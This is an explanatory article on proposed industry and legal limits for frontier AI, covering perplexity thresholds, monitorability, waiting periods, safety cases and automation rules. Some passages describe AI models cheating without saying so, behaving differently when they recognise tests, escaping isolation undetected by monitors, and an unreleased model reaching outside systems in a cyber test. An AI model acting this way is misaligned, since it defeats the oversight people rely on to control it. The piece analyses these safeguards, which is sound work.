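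Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's chief executive and president, broadened the proposal in a company statement on November 30. They call for evolving limits on how far superintelligence can exceed human intelligence. Developers would also have to show that their safeguards were sufficient before passing each of a series of capability thresholds.

To see what such a limit would measure, suppose a model gives the three correct tokens in a short piece of code probabilities of 90%, 50% and 20%. Multiplied together, these come to 0.09. The perplexity is the cube root of 1/0.09, or about 2.2, so the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing evenly among 2.2 options each time. OpenAI reports the natural logarithm, which is 0.80 here. For a text of n tokens,

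log-perplexity = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln pₙ) / n

Developers can calculate perplexity throughout initial training, so they could stop a run when it fell to an agreed limit. Perplexity also avoids the main weakness of compute thresholds. If researchers learn to train an equally good model with a third of the compute, the number of operations falls but the perplexity stays the same.

Mint's *What is perplexity metric* quotes Pachocki acknowledging four flaws in perplexity. Companies test on different texts, perplexity doesn't measure any task people care about, it doesn't reflect the gains from written reasoning, and nobody knows how low it can go.

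Log-perplexity is hard to compare across companies because it depends on how each one splits text into tokens. Suppose two models predict the same program equally well, each with a total loss of 80. If one company splits the program into 100 tokens and the other into 80, their log-perplexities are 0.80 and 1.00. That gap is almost as large as the improvement OpenAI reports between GPT-3.5 and the model that began producing groundbreaking mathematics. A developer close to a limit could therefore make its model look weaker by using longer tokens.

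Mowshowitz quotes Mustafa Suleyman, Microsoft's AI chief, suggesting that companies might need to divide by the number of bytes in the text instead. That would give both models the same score. The companies would still need a common text. Microsoft has shown that this is possible by testing its MAI-2 Base model on OpenAI's private dataset, with OpenAI's permission and the same tokenizer. It reported a log-perplexity of 0.819, close to GPT-5.6 Sol's.

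A perplexity limit doesn't account for later training, and this problem is harder to fix. Used alone, it would have treated GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 as nearly the same model. It would also encourage developers to stop initial training just short of the limit and put their effort into reasoning, which is why OpenAI wants other tests alongside it.

Not knowing the minimum makes it hard to decide how far apart successive limits should be. If the minimum on OpenAI's data is 0.50, going from 0.76 to 0.69 would remove 27% of the avoidable error, compared with 64% if the minimum is 0.65. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits, Warns Of Major Breakthroughs* reports that Pachocki expects new transformative abilities between 0.70 and 0.68, but that OpenAI doesn't know what they will be. Across that range, the typical probability of the correct token rises by only one percentage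 point, from about 50% to 51%. A smooth measure can therefore track a model's progress toward a limit without establishing where the limit should be.

### Tying the limit to monitoring

Altman and Brockman would base the conditions for passing the first threshold on monitorability, because models have become harder to monitor as they have grown more capable. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) defines monitorability as how reliably monitors can detect mistakes or unsafe behavior from a model's reasoning and actions. A model that writes down its intention to cheat is more monitorable than one that cheats without mentioning it.

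This condition addresses a problem with fixed thresholds. The same ability is less dangerous in a model that people can monitor well, so the permitted level of capability should depend on how well people can oversee the model. But a standard for oversight needs a threshold too. Suppose monitors had to catch at least 99% of the misbehavior planted by testers. A developer would need about 300 cases without a miss to be 95% confident of meeting that standard. Even then, a model that recognized the planted cases might behave differently in real use, and Pachocki expects models to get better at noticing when they are being tested.

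The proposal from OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki, doesn't specify the milestone, how to measure it, or who would verify it, according to a Reuters report cited in International Business Times' *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026). He also set no first limit or date, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits*.

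### Limits on pace

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published his own proposals a few hours before Altman and Brockman's statement. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, rejects a pause as infeasible and undesirable but wants the industry to slow down enough to make AI safe. He proposes a law for frontier companies with five parts:

- risk assessments before companies train new frontier models or use them internally, as well as before release;
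- mandatory tests and audits, with power for regulators to block dangerous models;
- independent evaluators with access similar to an employee's;
- a waiting period before a much more capable model can help build its successors;
- limits that stop capability from getting ahead of safety.

The waiting period would initially last 60 to 90 days, and a government agency could extend it. Companies could still use the new model for safety work. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) explains that the wait gives human researchers time to study a model before it influences the next one.

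Anthropic is testing a 14-day version. It has also postponed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, and will wait longer if it is not satisfied with its progress on safety and security. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* reports that no safety incident prompted the delay, and that the delay helped the company find and fix more than 18,000 internal security problems. Smaller-scale research has continued, so capability gains will probably be delayed by less than six weeks. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* reports that Amodei describes these measures as experiments, not permanent commitments.

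The faster research becomes, the more effect a waiting period has. The table shows how long each generation would take if work on the next one could not begin until the wait was over.

| Time to build the next model | With a 14-day wait | With a 90-day wait |
|---|---|---|
| 120 days | 134 days | 210 days |
| 30 days | 44 days | 120 days |
| 10 days | 24 days | 100 days |

If each model takes 120 days to develop, a 14-day wait increases the time between models by only 12%. If automation cut the work to 10 days, the same wait would more than double it. However fast the research became, a company could complete at most about 26 generations a year with a 14-day wait and four with a 90-day wait. This would prevent a feedback loop in which each generation arrives faster than the last without limit, though each generation could still be a large advance. The table overstates the delay, because researchers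 could keep working with older models during the wait.

A waiting period, unlike a threshold for the pace of research, doesn't require anyone to calculate whether progress has doubled. But evaluators would have to work quickly to use the wait. METR's estimate of Anthropic's acceleration as of July 15 took 113 days to reach the public, longer than even the 90-day wait.

The law would also have to define which models are capable enough to trigger a wait. A company could avoid the wait by making many small improvements, or by using an unfinished model before the waiting period begins. Andrew Yoon of CivAI, an AI safety nonprofit, thinks the proposed periods are too short and that nothing in the plan would stop progress from accelerating dramatically, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026).

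Amodei's fifth proposal includes an explicit capability threshold. According to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026), he considered a cap on the compute that companies use to make AI more capable, but would rather block the training or deployment of models that pass certain capability levels without matching safeguards. A government agency would choose the levels instead of companies that want to release their own models, but it would have to rely on the same inconclusive tests.

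### Safety cases and risk reports

Companies can also judge whether a model is safe enough from the evidence as a whole, instead of from a particular test. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe in a given setting. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September 2026, recommends requiring structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. It calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" because it is hard to make them as rigorous for AI as they are for aviation or nuclear power.

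By November 18, OpenAI had introduced safety cases and required a safety review at each step, from isolated research to staff use to public release. A single safety case can account for the different protections at each step. During training, when developers know least about a model's behavior, OpenAI relies more on isolation and monitoring. After release, it relies more on the model's own behavior and on controls in the product.

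A safety case can underestimate risk if it wrongly assumes that protections fail independently. Suppose isolation fails in 1% of a model's escape attempts, and monitors miss 5% of escapes. If these failures are independent, one attempt in 2,000 leads to an undetected escape. If the same skills defeat both protections, the figure could be as high as one in 100, which is 20 times as high. A safety case requires the developer to state and defend the assumption of independence. Passing a hacking test doesn't require this. Even with a safety case, someone still has to decide whether a risk of one in 2,000 is acceptable.

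In July, an unreleased OpenAI model reached outside systems during a cyber test. OpenAI calls this the Hugging Face incident, after a platform for sharing AI models, and concluded from it that it should not rely on isolation as its only protection.

Anthropic's risk reports play a similar role for the whole company. They can combine tests with evidence about security, staff use and the models' behavior, which helps when no single result is decisive. In June 2026, Anthropic proposed legally requiring frontier developers to publish a report at least every six months, according to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*. If time horizons double every four months, they would nearly triple in the six months between reports, so regular reports can't replace checks before each major training run.

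Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, values these reports because they often reveal alarming or embarrassing facts about the companies. But he doesn't see how a law could specify a report that an unwilling company couldn't easily game. A report is useful if its writers follow the spirit of the exercise, but readers can do no more than notice when they don't. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* recommends that an independent evaluator publish a review of each developer's tests and risk reports. Readers would then need to trust the company less, but they would still have to trust the evaluator's judgment.

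Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project object more fundamentally, according to Common Dreams. They think regulating models case by case will fail because nobody can reliably determine how dangerous a model will become. Companies could then carry on dangerously "with a stamp of approval". If they are right, more honest authors and better auditors would not be enough, because the necessary evidence doesn't exist.

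### Graded levels and early warnings

Policies can keep capability thresholds but make each one less decisive. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has two levels, High and Critical, but in practice OpenAI has added smaller steps. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026), the company began applying stricter monitoring to all reinforcement learning and tool-based tests for models at least as capable as Sol. When it decided on August 7 that Astra might have critical cyber abilities, it extended the monitoring to everything Astra did with tools.

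Under these rules, OpenAI expects staff to pause an activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that a serious alert is false. The system adds an estimated 20% to the computing cost of the activity it monitors. OpenAI could therefore respond to preliminary evidence about Astra by increasing protection at a high but bearable cost, without first settling whether the model had reached Critical.

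Smaller steps also reduce the incentive to dispute a classification. If a company must adopt $100 million of safeguards all at once, a single test result can cost it the full amount. If the safeguards are split into four equal steps, each result can cost it $25 million. The company may have to argue about four thresholds instead of one, but a mistake at any of them does less damage.

The lowest level can serve as an early warning if it uses a task that models should manage before the dangerous one. On AISI's 32-step simulated attack, Opus 4.6 averaged 16 steps but never finished. A warning level at 16 steps would have flagged that model, which came out in February, about two months before Anthropic announced the first model to complete the attack. But regulators would have to choose the number in advance, which is harder than choosing it in hindsight.

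Early warnings also depend on models passing through the intermediate levels. GPT-5.6 Sol never solved AISI's hardest range, but GPT-6 Astra solved it in every completed run. If an ability arrives that quickly, a model may skip several levels, and developers would need all the corresponding safeguards ready before testing it.

### Rules for fully automated development

Narayanan, who expects people to keep doing essential parts of AI research, would rather regulate fully automated AI development than set thresholds for compute or harm. Amodei similarly distinguishes between using AI to help with development and letting it build its successor without human participation. Amodei says models can't yet build their successors this way but may be able to in the near future.

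A rule like this concerns how a company works, so evaluators could apply it without knowing what the next model will be able to do. They could check who chose the experiments, who approved changes to the training code, and who started the run. They would not need to estimate how fast progress would have been without AI, which was the main difficulty with Anthropic's doubling threshold. The rule could also apply before a dangerous successor exists.

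The rule's threshold depends on the word "fully", so a company could speed up its research many times over without triggering the rule, as long as people still did a small share of the work. Yoon makes a related criticism of Amodei's plan, saying it would let companies get dangerously close to full self-improvement.

A company could also keep people involved in name only. Someone who approves 500 changes in an eight-hour day has less than a minute for each, too little time to understand a substantial change to a training program. Lawmakers could reserve certain decisions for people, such as starting a large training run or weakening a monitor, and require them to record their reasons. Evaluators could sample those records and ask the signers to explain what they approved.

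### Who would enforce the limits?

Amodei thinks only a law can make every company comply. Altman and Brockman want shared standards so that cautious developers don't fall behind careless ones, but according to UA.News, they don't explain what role governments would have or what would happen to a company that broke the rules. OpenAI has separately said it wants mandatory national rules based on capability, and it supports California bills on independent safety assessments and standards for AI auditors.

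Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research organization, agrees with much of Amodei's essay but doubts that Anthropic will act on it. He wrote on X that the company had supported only one federal bill. According to Common Dreams, that bill, an October draft, would have overridden some state AI laws. It would also have limited the government's power to block dangerous models unless they posed an imminent catastrophic threat.

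Access for outside evaluators matters for all five approaches. Evaluators need the base model to check its perplexity, internal logs to check a waiting period, and unpublished evidence to check a safety case. Anthropic and OpenAI have both promised evaluators access similar to an employee's, but Mowshowitz reports that neither has fully provided it, partly to protect trade secrets.
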